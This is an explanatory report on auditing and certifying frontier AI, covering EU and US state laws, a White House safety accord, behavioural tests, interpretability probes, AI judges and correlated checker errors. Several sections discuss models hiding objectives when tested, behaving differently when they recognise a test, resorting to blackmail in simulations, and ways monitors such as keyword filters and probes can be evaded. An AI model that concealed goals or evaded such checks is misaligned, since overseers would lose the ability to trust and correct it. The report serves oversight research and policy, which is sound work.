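People died in Comet airliners before engineers learned to change the windows. Similar early losses may be tolerable on the roads, because human drivers already kill tens of thousands of Americans every year. Waymo cites a RAND study that found that putting slightly safer cars on the road early would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

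That argument fails when the first accident could be a catastrophe, such as an AI model helping someone make a weapon that kills millions. A clean record is then weak evidence that the risk is low, because even if the chance of such an event were 1% a year, ten years would pass without one about 90% of the time.

Downer's advice on reactors is useful in such cases. If nobody can know how likely a meltdown is, governments should study the damage one would cause. A US study did this in 1957, but another in 1975 concluded that major accidents were too improbable to plan for. As a result, evacuation plans dealt with small leaks, and at the time of Fukushima the US regulator's fallout models extended only 50 miles. Operators also put several reactors on one site, where an accident at one can endanger the others. A regulator of AI could similarly ask how much damage a model could do if its safeguards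 failed completely, and restrict the model's access to money, computers or dangerous information accordingly.

Other harms are survivable but hard to detect. If a model gives slightly worse medical advice than its predecessor, a few more patients will fall ill, and their doctors will have no more reason to suspect the model than doctors had to suspect Vioxx when a patient had a heart attack. The company could randomly assign users to the old or new model and compare their health later, but it would need their consent and access to their medical records. It would also release about 30 more models before it had a year of results, at a rate of four every seven weeks.

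## Audits of AI models that their makers cannot explain

AI companies often replace a frontier model before it has much of a service record, so regulators may have to rely on audits for assurance about it. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require AI audits or prepare for them, but most of their rules have not yet taken effect. The rules focus audits mainly on a company's procedures and much less on the model itself, which the company's staff can't explain.

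### Self-assessment under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Some of these are AI components of products that already need a notified body's approval, such as medical scanners. Others serve sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as ranking job applicants, marking students' work and judging whether someone can repay a loan. Makers must manage the risks, use suitable data, keep records, and build systems that are accurate, secure and open to human oversight.

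For most uses on the list, the maker does the conformity assessment itself and needs no outside review. A company that sells a program for ranking job applicants checks its own quality management system and technical documents against the Act, then signs a declaration that the program complies and puts the CE mark on it. For the medical scanner, the notified body that assesses the device also assesses the AI.

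The Act is stricter about biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions. Makers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the European Commission. Otherwise a notified body must do the assessment. It can examine the training data and run its own tests. It can also ask for the trained model and its parameters, but only after every other reasonable method has proved insufficient.

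Harmonised standards turn the Act's general language into technical requirements. European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request. The Act calls for representative data, for example, and a standard can specify how to measure whether data is representative. Once the EU publishes a standard's reference in its Official Journal, authorities presume that any system meeting the standard complies with the corresponding part of the Act. Autischer and colleagues point out that certifiers have no objective criteria to apply without such standards.

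The standards were still incomplete when they tried to certify their emotion-recognition model. Because that model is a biometric system, a company that wanted to sell it could not have relied on self-assessment under the Act, however well the model did on Fraunhofer's questionnaire. (They had also tested it on only two of the questionnaire's six subjects.)

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The delay gives the standards organisations time to finish. It also lets the company with the hiring program sell it for another 16 months without declaring that it complies.

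The EU AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which do not count as high-risk systems merely because they are powerful. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft, but no notified body has to approve a model before release.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than the EU by requiring an outside audit of frontier developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state as unique in this respect. The state's House passed the bill, SB 315, by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

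The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit rule to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

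Every year the company must hire an auditor to check whether it has complied. The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, though the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor's signed report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also explain the auditor's methods and disclose any conflicts of interest among the audit staff.

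The audit mostly holds a company to promises it wrote itself. For example, one company's framework might forbid releasing a model that raises untrained people's success rate at a dangerous laboratory procedure by at least 30 percentage points, while another's might set the limit at 60. A model that raises the rate by 45 points would break the first company's rule, but the second company could release it and still receive a clean report. The audit is still useful because a company that skips its own tests now risks having an outsider report it.

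Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a copy of the audit report, but it may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity from the copy. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy. The company must keep the full version, but the law does not give the state a clear right to see it.

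Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, which only the attorney general can seek. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 0.2% of that revenue. Such a company may worry more about a published report that lists its broken promises.

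### Registering auditors in California and Virginia

Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but sets up no body to decide who has it. Two other states have started with that problem. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California's SB 813 tells a state agency to convene working groups that will develop standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, the state's term for outside AI auditors. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and forbids anyone who is not on it to offer or conduct an AI audit. (The Transparency Coalition is an advocacy group whose staff testified on the California bills.)

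The governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An earlier version had more detail about who would do the auditing. The California State Assembly said that version would create a commission on AI standards and safety, and would cover both audits of compliance with state law and assessments against an "advanced safety standard".

Virginia's HB 797 is more cautious. It directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

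The three states have therefore built different parts of a system. Illinois will require annual audits without licensing auditors, while California will register auditors but has no equivalent audit requirement. A company in Illinois could use California's register to choose an auditor, but does not have to. How much it could learn from the register will depend on the conditions for joining it.

### The White House accord

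On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a two-page accord on the safety of frontier models. Later announcements list xAI under its parent company, SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the White House published for them in December.

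| Commitment | First deadlines |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks whether they work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
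| An independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

This resembles financial auditing at large companies, where a committee of directors oversees internal and external auditors. It lets an outside auditor report bad news to someone other than the managers responsible. But the auditor's task is to check whether the controls work, which is easier than checking whether they are enough. A monitor that blocks every request containing the name of a known poison works as intended, but it would miss a request that describes the poison without naming it.

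Desai points out that the accord does not establish who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Stan reports that the companies have no deadline for completing an audit, so a company that signs a contract with an auditor on 31 December has met its commitment even if the auditor has not started. Faisal (2026) adds in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls will monitor.

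The accord also has no means of enforcement. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models".

### What an auditor can examine

An auditor who has access to a frontier model can draw on four kinds of evidence. Suppose a developer claims that its model will not help anyone make a biological weapon and has no hidden aims. The auditor could begin with documents, such as training records, safety test results and incident logs. These show what the company did and what it knew. They can also reveal omissions, such as a test that the company ran on an early version but never repeated on the released one.

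Next, the auditor could interview staff. An engineer may mention a worrying result that isn't in the final report, or admit that the team had two days for a test that needed two weeks. Interviews can help the auditor learn more of what the developer knows, but they don't explain how the model works.

The auditor could also test the model's behaviour by asking it thousands of questions about dangerous biology and giving it tasks in which it could gain something by deceiving its user. The results depend partly on which version the auditor gets. A public version may give no answer because a separate filter blocked the question. To find out what the model can do, the auditor needs a version without the filter, which only the company can supply.

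Finally, the auditor could study the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes while answering a particular question. Researchers can sometimes find patterns in activations that match a recognisable idea. They can also remove or alter a pattern to see whether the answer changes.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI assurance levels that indicate how thorough an audit was. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. Higher levels require deeper access and rely less on trust, and at level 4 verification is continuous and can withstand attempts to deceive the auditors. These levels would help with the accord, under which a two-week test and a year-long investigation could both count as an outside audit. However, they don't rate the model itself. A level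 3 audit could find a model dangerous when a level 1 audit of the same model had found nothing.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. It covers the evaluators' independence, their access and what they may publish. An evaluator can use such a standard to turn down a job on bad terms, which is difficult for a small organisation to do alone because the developer can hire a more obliging evaluator.

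### The argument against relying on behaviour

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, May 2026) argues that even very good behavioural tests cannot support some of the claims regulators care about most. Tests can show that a model has an ability, because the model only has to use it once. They can't show in the same way that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hid its objective whenever it was tested would leave the same record as a model that never had one.

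| Claim | Behavioural tests | Evidence from inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or errors stay within set limits | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a particular ability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, treaties, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. For each, they compared how much access to a model the accepted evidence seems to presume with how much outside evaluators routinely get. They call any shortfall the audit gap, and all seven cases they discuss in detail had one. They rated the gap most serious for SB 53, a Californian law that requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. It was least serious for Singapore's AI Verify, because ordinary tests can check many of the claims it covers.

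These ratings depend on judgement, since few laws specify how to verify a claim. A company can comply with SB 53 without proving that its model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu accept this and say they are measuring whether an outsider could check the claim, not whether a company has broken the law. They call a claim that fails this test "fragile", meaning that it may be true but the evidence for it is weaker than people assume.

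The argument is strongest for a model that hides its objective perfectly. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden objective, and a model without one always passes. If a model with one also always passes, the suspicion stays at 10% after any number of tests. But if the hiding model gives itself away in one test out of 100, it would get through 300 tests only about 5% of the time, and a clean record would reduce the suspicion to

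(0.1 × 0.049) / (0.1 × 0.049 + 0.9) ≈ 0.5%.

Behavioural tests can provide good evidence against a hidden objective if the model would conceal it poorly. But nobody knows how often a given model would reveal such an objective. If it did so once in 100,000 tests, 300 tests that found nothing would barely reduce an auditor's suspicion. Newer models may also reveal hidden objectives less often, and some models already behave differently when they recognise a test.

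### Looking inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu propose that laws limit the weight given to behavioural evidence. Developers already let some evaluators test models before release, and Seth and Sankarapu want them to let these evaluators also collect three kinds of evidence from inside the models.

One auditing method is a linear probe. Researchers record a model's activations while it gives answers they know to be honest or deceptive. They then look for a weighted sum of those activations that is high for deceptive answers and low for honest ones, and calculate the same sum for new answers. In another method, activation patching, researchers copy some activations from one answer into another to find out which ones change the result. Evaluators could also compare a model before and after a stage of training, which might show that the training made the model hide a tendency without removing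 it.

The evidence for probes is encouraging. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in realistic tests while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They also cite research that found models whose internal inclination to refuse a request fell sharply partway through their reasoning, a change that an observer could not have seen from the output.

A 1% error rate matters a lot when deception is rare. If a model deceives in 100 out of a million answers, a probe this accurate would flag between 95 and 99 of them, along with about 10,000 honest ones. Fewer than one in 100 flagged answers would be deceptive. A flag therefore couldn't prove that a particular answer was a lie, but flagging would reduce the number of answers an auditor has to read from a million to about 10,000.

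Seth and Sankarapu describe a game in which teams of researchers tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Teams with tools for looking inside the model did much better than a team that was denied the data. Because the teams differed in both tools and data, the result supports giving auditors broad access more than it supports any one method. The organisers had also planted the objective, so the teams knew there was something to find.

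The objection to behavioural tests can also be made against probes. Researchers train a probe to detect deception using examples, so it may miss kinds of deception that the examples don't include. A probe result that shows no deception is therefore open to much the same doubt as a behavioural test that finds none. If the developer trains the model until the probe stops flagging it, the model may learn to deceive in a way the probe can't detect. Seth and Sankarapu themselves say that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone, and cite studies in which some of the more ambitious methods did worse than simple probes.

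Probes are still useful despite this objection, because a model would have to evade two kinds of check instead of one. A stronger reply is that a regulator may not need to know that a model has no hidden objective. Market regulators can't tell what a trading firm's neural network has learned, but they can make the firm put limits on its orders. Similarly, an AI developer could restrict which systems its model can reach, have every risky action checked, and test those controls on a model it has trained to get around them. The auditor would then check a claim about the controls, which behavioural tests can support.

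Seth and Sankarapu anticipate part of this reply. They cite research in which such controls greatly reduced how often models resorted to blackmail in a simulated conflict, but object that the underlying tendency remained. The objection is serious if the controls might fail or if the model becomes able to defeat them. Harm from information is also hard to limit. A payment over the limit can be blocked or reversed, but once a model has explained how to make a weapon, nobody can take the explanation back.

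### Evaluators who work inside the company

Seth and Sankarapu use a scale of access that runs from testing a model's behaviour to embedding state evaluators in the company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies. An annual auditor sees mainly what the company has kept and chosen to present. An embedded evaluator could watch a training run as it happens, ask about an odd result the same day, and hear which employees are worried. Downer found that FAA staff learn whom to trust at a manufacturer in much the same way.

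Two critics, Chiodo and Edwards, have raised the problems of capture and redaction. Capture means that the evaluators gradually come to see things as the company does, even if nobody bribes them. They may depend on its engineers for explanations, eat lunch with them every day, and hope to work for the company later at a much higher salary. A regulator can reduce the danger by paying the evaluators itself, moving them regularly and restricting the jobs they may take afterwards. The US nuclear regulator, which keeps inspectors based at power plants, normally moves each of them to another site within seven years.

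Moving evaluators between companies makes it harder for any one company to win them over. But in AI, evaluators may need many months to learn how one company trains and tests its models, and until then they are easier to mislead. Pairing each newcomer with a colleague who has evaluated the company for two years would preserve some of that knowledge, and the company would have to win over both of them.

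Redaction matters because evaluators can protect the public only if someone outside the company learns what they find. Companies have good reasons to remove some details. It would be dangerous to publish exactly how a model had helped design a virus, or a list of unfixed security holes. But a bad report would also embarrass the company, and readers can't tell whether it removed a passage to protect the public or to protect its share price.

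Amodei's proposal limits what a company may redact. A rule could, for example, let the company remove the method for making the virus but not the finding that the model had supplied one. How well such limits work depends on who applies them. An official with a security clearance could read the full report and decide whether each removal was justified. Illinois has no such reviewer, because the attorney general receives the same kind of redacted copy as the public.

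### Who is qualified, and who pays

Auditing a frontier model takes two kinds of expertise, and few organisations have both. Desai explains that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how to attack them, while professional auditors know how to examine a company's controls and judge evidence. Neither background, Desai adds, qualifies someone to assess everything. An accountant might confirm that a company ran all 40 of its planned safety tests without noticing that the tests were too easy. A machine-learning researcher might find a serious flaw in the model but never ask whether the company had tested the version it sells.

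The supply of experienced evaluators also looks small compared with the demand. Seth and Sankarapu treat four organisations as the core of the field: UK AISI, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI. Companies can't simply hire UK AISI, which is a government institute. Six companies promised the White House that each would have an outside auditor by the end of December 2026. Large accounting and security firms can add staff, but they will recruit from the same pool as the AI companies, which can pay more.

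The Illinois law makes it easier for such firms to qualify, because an auditor can meet part of the competence requirement through experience "employing or contracting with" people who have technical expertise in frontier safety. An accounting firm could therefore sign the report while a subcontractor does the difficult testing, which would create another chain of reliance, though the report must list the people involved in the audit.

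Accreditation could show which auditors are competent. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before an audit begins, and independent review of the auditors' work. Desai's firm would probably do well under these rules, but they are standard in other kinds of auditing. An accreditor of AI auditors could also test applicants on models with planted flaws, counting both missed flaws and false alarms, so that a reputable accounting firm that cannot examine a model would fail.

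Competent auditors still need a reason to report what they find. Under the Illinois law, neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's results. But the company chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year. Factories in Gujarat had the same power over their auditors, and the auditors reported far more honestly after researchers took that power away and had some of the readings rechecked.

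A state could adapt that scheme by charging every large developer a fee, using the money to pay auditors, and choosing which auditor each developer gets. It would have to allow for the small number of auditors, some of whom might have worked for the company being audited or its rivals. The state could also pay for back-checks on a sample of the tests.

Even if a neutral party paid auditors, they would still depend on developers for access. Most outside evaluators today see a model before release only because its developer lets them, and an organisation that publishes harsh findings may worry about being refused access next time. Illinois will give auditors a legal right to the materials they need, but only if the company has chosen to hire them.

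## Using AI tools to assess AI-designed systems

Few people can audit an AI model, and nobody can read AI-written code as fast as an AI system produces it. A certifier without enough experts can use AI tools for some of the checking, but then has to decide how much to trust them.

### Certifiers that already use AI

In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa. Its tasks include summarising reports of side effects, comparing drug labels, reviewing trial plans and identifying which sites to inspect first (Athni, 2026, *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*). The FDA has said that more than 70% of its staff use Elsa voluntarily.

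According to RAPS's *FDA*, officials said that month that Elsa, the agency's generative AI tool, could not hallucinate, or make things up, when used on a library of documents. NBC Palm Springs (2025) reported that three FDA employees told CNN in July that Elsa had cited studies that did not exist. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* quotes one source as saying, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." The FDA's commissioner replied that nobody had to use Elsa.

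In May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and began connecting it to a new platform that combines more than 40 sources of company submissions and other data. The agency says that human experts verify everything that goes into Elsa, its analysis and how staff use the results. It gives no error rate, so an outsider cannot tell how much checking Elsa's work needs. The experts are also short of time. The government dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and later rehired some, but *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency was still short of staff in November 2026.

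The *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's audit regulator, lists five kinds of error, including invented information and omissions. Omissions are much harder to catch. An FDA reviewer can expose an invented study by looking it up, but to discover that a summary left out a death, the reviewer has to read the original reports, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

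Audit firms, for which the FRC wrote its guidance, also use AI. The FRC's *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (2025) examines how the six largest firms in Britain approve their own software. Most had well-established procedures, but firms were still adapting them to the risks of AI. Only two explicitly recorded a tool's limitations on the approval form. Scottish Financial News' *FRC* reports that none formally measured whether the tools improved audits. CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit* explains that auditors in the United States use generative AI mostly for administration and research, and that recent changes to the auditing rules do not specifically cover AI.

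US inspectors found deficiencies in 28% of the EY audits they examined in 2024 and 5% of those they examined in 2025, according to TheCorporateCounsel.net's *AI* (2026). EY partly credits AI tools for the improvement, but the $1 billion programme that included them also paid for training and changed how teams divide their work, so nobody can tell what AI contributed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) also suggests that inspectors may be under pressure to go easy on the largest firms.

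Financial supervisors use AI mainly to search and sort documents. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has a program called Heimdall that reads the questionnaires banks submit about new directors and flags answers for a supervisor to examine.

### AI models as judges

AI developers often have one model, called a judge, grade another model's answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written them. The researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank that answer received from the other seven.

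All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The effect appeared both with and without detailed grading criteria. Showing the judges the models' names reduced it by about 0.09 places.

Each comparison concerns a single answer, so the answer's quality cannot explain the gap. Shared mistakes could explain some of it. If a model has wrongly learned from its training data that a drug is safe in pregnancy, it will recommend the drug when it answers and mark that recommendation as correct when it grades, whether or not it can recognise its own writing.

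Other tests have found little or no favouritism. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong tendency for judges to be lenient towards models from their own developer. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no favouritism in a multilingual test, after allowing for real differences in quality. The size of the effect seems to depend on the task and the models, so a certifier would have to measure it on the kind of work the judge will do.

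### The regress of trust

Suppose an AI system designs a flight control program, and a certifier uses an AI tool to check it for faults. If the tool reports none, this is reassuring only if it would probably have reported a fault had there been one, so someone has to assess the tool. If the certifier uses a second tool to do this, someone has to assess that one too. A person assessing the first tool must be able to tell whether its verdicts are right, but the certifier may have used the tool because nobody could follow the AI system's work.

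Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, described a version of this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program that translates the source code programmers write into instructions a computer can run. Thompson showed how to alter a compiler so that it added a secret password of his own whenever it translated the program that checks users' passwords.

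Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this, so Thompson added another trick. A compiler is a program, and programmers use the current version to translate the source code of the next. The altered compiler recognised its own source code and added both tricks to the translation, so Thompson could then delete them from the source code. Programmers could read every line of that code and find nothing wrong, but if they translated it with the existing compiler, they would get a new compiler that still added the secret password. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

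Thompson's fault was deliberate, but an accidental one can spread in a similar way. If a company uses one AI model to write both the training data and the tests for the next, a flaw in the first model can affect both the second model and the tests that should reveal the flaw.

### How aviation qualifies ordinary tools

Aircraft manufacturers also use software to write and check software. The rules for trusting it are in DO-330, a standard published alongside DO-178C in 2011. A manufacturer must qualify a tool (show that it is reliable enough) only if the tool replaces some of the required work and nobody verifies its output.

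Manufacturers seldom qualify a compiler, because engineers test the compiled program. For level A software, the most critical kind, engineers must also account for any compiled instructions that do not come from the source code. These would include the instructions that accept Thompson's secret password, which engineers could find unless someone had also tampered with the tools they used to look.

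If nobody verifies a tool's output, the required effort depends on the harm a faulty tool could do. The levels below apply to tools used on level A software, and level 1 is the strictest.

| What the tool does | What a faulty tool could do | Qualification level |
|---|---|---|
| Writes part of the flight software | Insert an error | 1 |
| Checks the software and lets engineers skip other work | Miss an error that the skipped work might have caught | 4 |
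| Checks the software | Miss an error | 5 |

At level 1, the manufacturer has to develop the tool about as carefully as the flight software. At level 5, it only has to show that the tool works as intended and doesn't have to examine the source code.

If the tool measures which conditions the tests have covered, engineers could check it using the four tests of the landing gear horn. When they remove the test below 500 feet, the tool should report that no test shows the effect of height. The engineers can work this out by hand, so they don't need another tool to check the first one.

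Small examples are good evidence about a tool that applies the same written rules to large and small programs. A language model might handle a small example correctly and still miss a fault in a million lines of code. It might also give different results for the same program on different days. A certifier can plant known faults in realistic programs and count how many the model finds. By the rule of three, the model would have to find about 300 planted faults without a miss to show that it misses fewer than 1%. The planted faults would also have to resemble those that AI designers make.

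### Two checkers that make the same mistakes

A second AI checker would seem to help a great deal. If each checker misses 10% of faults and their errors are independent, both miss 1%. If the errors have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is

0.1 × 0.1 + r × √(0.1 × 0.9) × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.01 + 0.09r

At a correlation of 1, the checkers miss exactly the same faults, and the second adds nothing.

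| Correlation between errors | Faults that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.26 | 33 |
| 0.36 | 42 |
| 1 | 100 |

The two middle values come from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026), which tested how often pairs of models accept the same false claim. The study used 15 models and read each model's verdict from both its text and its internal activations. With one way of reading the activations, the correlation averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families.

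Choosing a checker from another model family made errors less alike but did little to stop false claims getting through. The two models in a pair both accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family, and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another method of reading the activations, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

The general version of the formula helps explain this. Suppose a certifier replaces one of two related checkers with an unrelated one that misses 15% of faults instead of 10%. The correlation falls from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share that both miss is

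0.1 × 0.15 + 0.26 × √(0.1 × 0.9) × √(0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 4.3%

compared with 4.2% before. The new checker's lower accuracy has cancelled out the benefit of its different origin.

Larger panels have the same trouble. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Across 1,000 pairs of sentences, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

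9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that nine independent models of the same quality would have reached about 94%. The models all agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on about 29 of them.

Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the result was similar when the models had to choose the better of two answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. A certifier that switches to better models should therefore see fewer mistakes, but a second model will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

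When an AI tool checks an AI-designed system, the tool itself needs checking, and adding more AI checkers of the same kind does not solve this problem. The chain of checks could end with a small proof checker, measurements of real outcomes, a checker with a truly separate origin, or people who can explain the work.

### A proof checker small enough to read

A proof checker is a small program that confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. An AI system may find a very long proof in a way that nobody understands, but the checker only has to check the steps. The core of a checker can be short enough for experts to read in full, and if they still worry about bugs, they can run the proof through another checker that different people wrote.

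Suppose a mathematician asks an AI system to prove that there is a fast method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square grids of numbers), one that takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations. The system returns a very long proof, and Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepts it.

A mathematician who trusts Lean still has to read the statement it checked, because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. The formal statement should say that there is a number C such that, for every n, some method needs at most C × n^2.25 operations to multiply two n × n matrices. But the AI system might have written that for every n, there is a number C such that some method needs at most C × n^2.25 operations. This version lets C grow with n. The method taught in schools takes about 2n³ operations, so it satisfies the new statement with C = 2n^0.75, and a proof would not show that a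 faster method exists.

Proof checkers can also verify software. The C compiler CompCert has a machine-checked proof that its translations keep the meaning of the original program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and a range of other compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. They found errors in CompCert too, but only in parts the proof did not cover.

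A proof that an AI-written program meets its formal requirement could greatly reduce what people have to read. The requirement for the landing gear horn is one sentence, even if the program that implements it runs to thousands of lines. People still have to check the formal requirement for errors, such as an "and" that should be an "or". A proof also cannot show that the requirement is safe. The MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, did what its requirements specified and was still unsafe. For some systems, nobody can write the formal requirement. An engineer cannot define a runway in terms of pixel brightness, so a proof cannot establish that a network identifies runways correctly.

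### Outcomes measured in the world

A drug trial ends the regress in a different way, because the patients' recovery does not depend on whether anyone understood the molecule or the software that designed it. Certifiers can also judge a checking tool by its results. The FDA could take 200 old applications in which its reviewers found a serious problem and count how often Elsa's summaries include that problem. It would have to choose problems that never became public, since Elsa's underlying model might otherwise have been trained on news reports about them.

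Such a test needs cases with known answers, and AI cannot supply all of them. Kohli cites a mathematical result by Dorner and colleagues on using an AI judge to reduce the number of answers people must check. If the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce that number by more than half. For example, if experts would have to check 2,000 answers without the judge to measure a model's error rate, they would still have to check at least 1,000 with it.

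The other drawback is delay. A certifier can already score a tool against past cases, but a new kind of fault will show up in the results only after it has caused harm.

### Checkers of separate origin

David A. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) describes a remedy for Thompson's trick that uses an unrelated compiler as an independent check. An investigator translates the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler, then uses the resulting copy of the suspect compiler to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final result should match it bit for bit. A hidden password trick would make the two differ, unless the unrelated compiler contained the same trick.

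The remedy works because there is exactly one right result and because a different programmer is unlikely to have hidden an identical trick. AI checkers usually meet neither condition. Two sound reviews of an aircraft design may use different words, so a certifier cannot compare them bit for bit. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text, and the measured correlations suggest that coming from different companies is weak evidence that they are independent. A checker that works in another way is a better choice. For an AI-designed bracket, a certifier could use a physics simulation or break a few samples in a laboratory.

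Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to detect some errors that two models share without knowing the right answers. The certifier asks both models to judge two contradictory claims separately, such as "bracket A is stronger than bracket B" and "bracket A is weaker than bracket B". If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted a false claim. Suppose both models accept the false claim in ten such pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. The test reveals those six shared errors. In the other four pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so its answers are consistent and the test misses the shared error. The models can therefore share errors even when the test finds none.

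### People who can explain the work

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits, in which an AI company's staff explain their work without AI's help. The audits would make sure that at least some people could still understand that work. How much the staff would have to know depends on the subject.

| Required depth | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the code behaves, and how the team did the work |
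| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | The inside of a trained model and the causes of its behaviour |

A team can pass the audit, fail it, or pass on condition that it fills a minor gap by a deadline. A failure pauses releases, including those for internal use. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its right to release anything and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. Teams get little notice and have to show that they understood the work when they approved it, so last-minute study should not be enough to pass.

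Bodkin and colleagues support the proposal with data on code review from 224 organisations that publish AI software. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from a typical regular contributor rose by 183%. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier rate for code with signs of AI use and to 46% for other code. Humans continued to review about 80% of changes without signs of AI use.

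These figures suggest that reviewers write about as many comments as before, but on nearly three times as much code. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since clean code needs fewer of them, and practice inside the leading AI companies may differ. But Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments in which programmers learned a new software library with or without AI help. Those with AI help understood less, were worse at reading code, and were not much faster on average.

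The auditors may use AI to prepare, but they must grade the answers from their own understanding. The regress therefore ends with people, for the parts of the work that people can explain. The table's last row exempts the rest. Bodkin and colleagues do not expect staff to explain a model's internals beyond what the industry as a whole understands, because otherwise every team would fail. A team could therefore explain all of its training code and pass the audit without knowing why the resulting model gives a dangerous answer.

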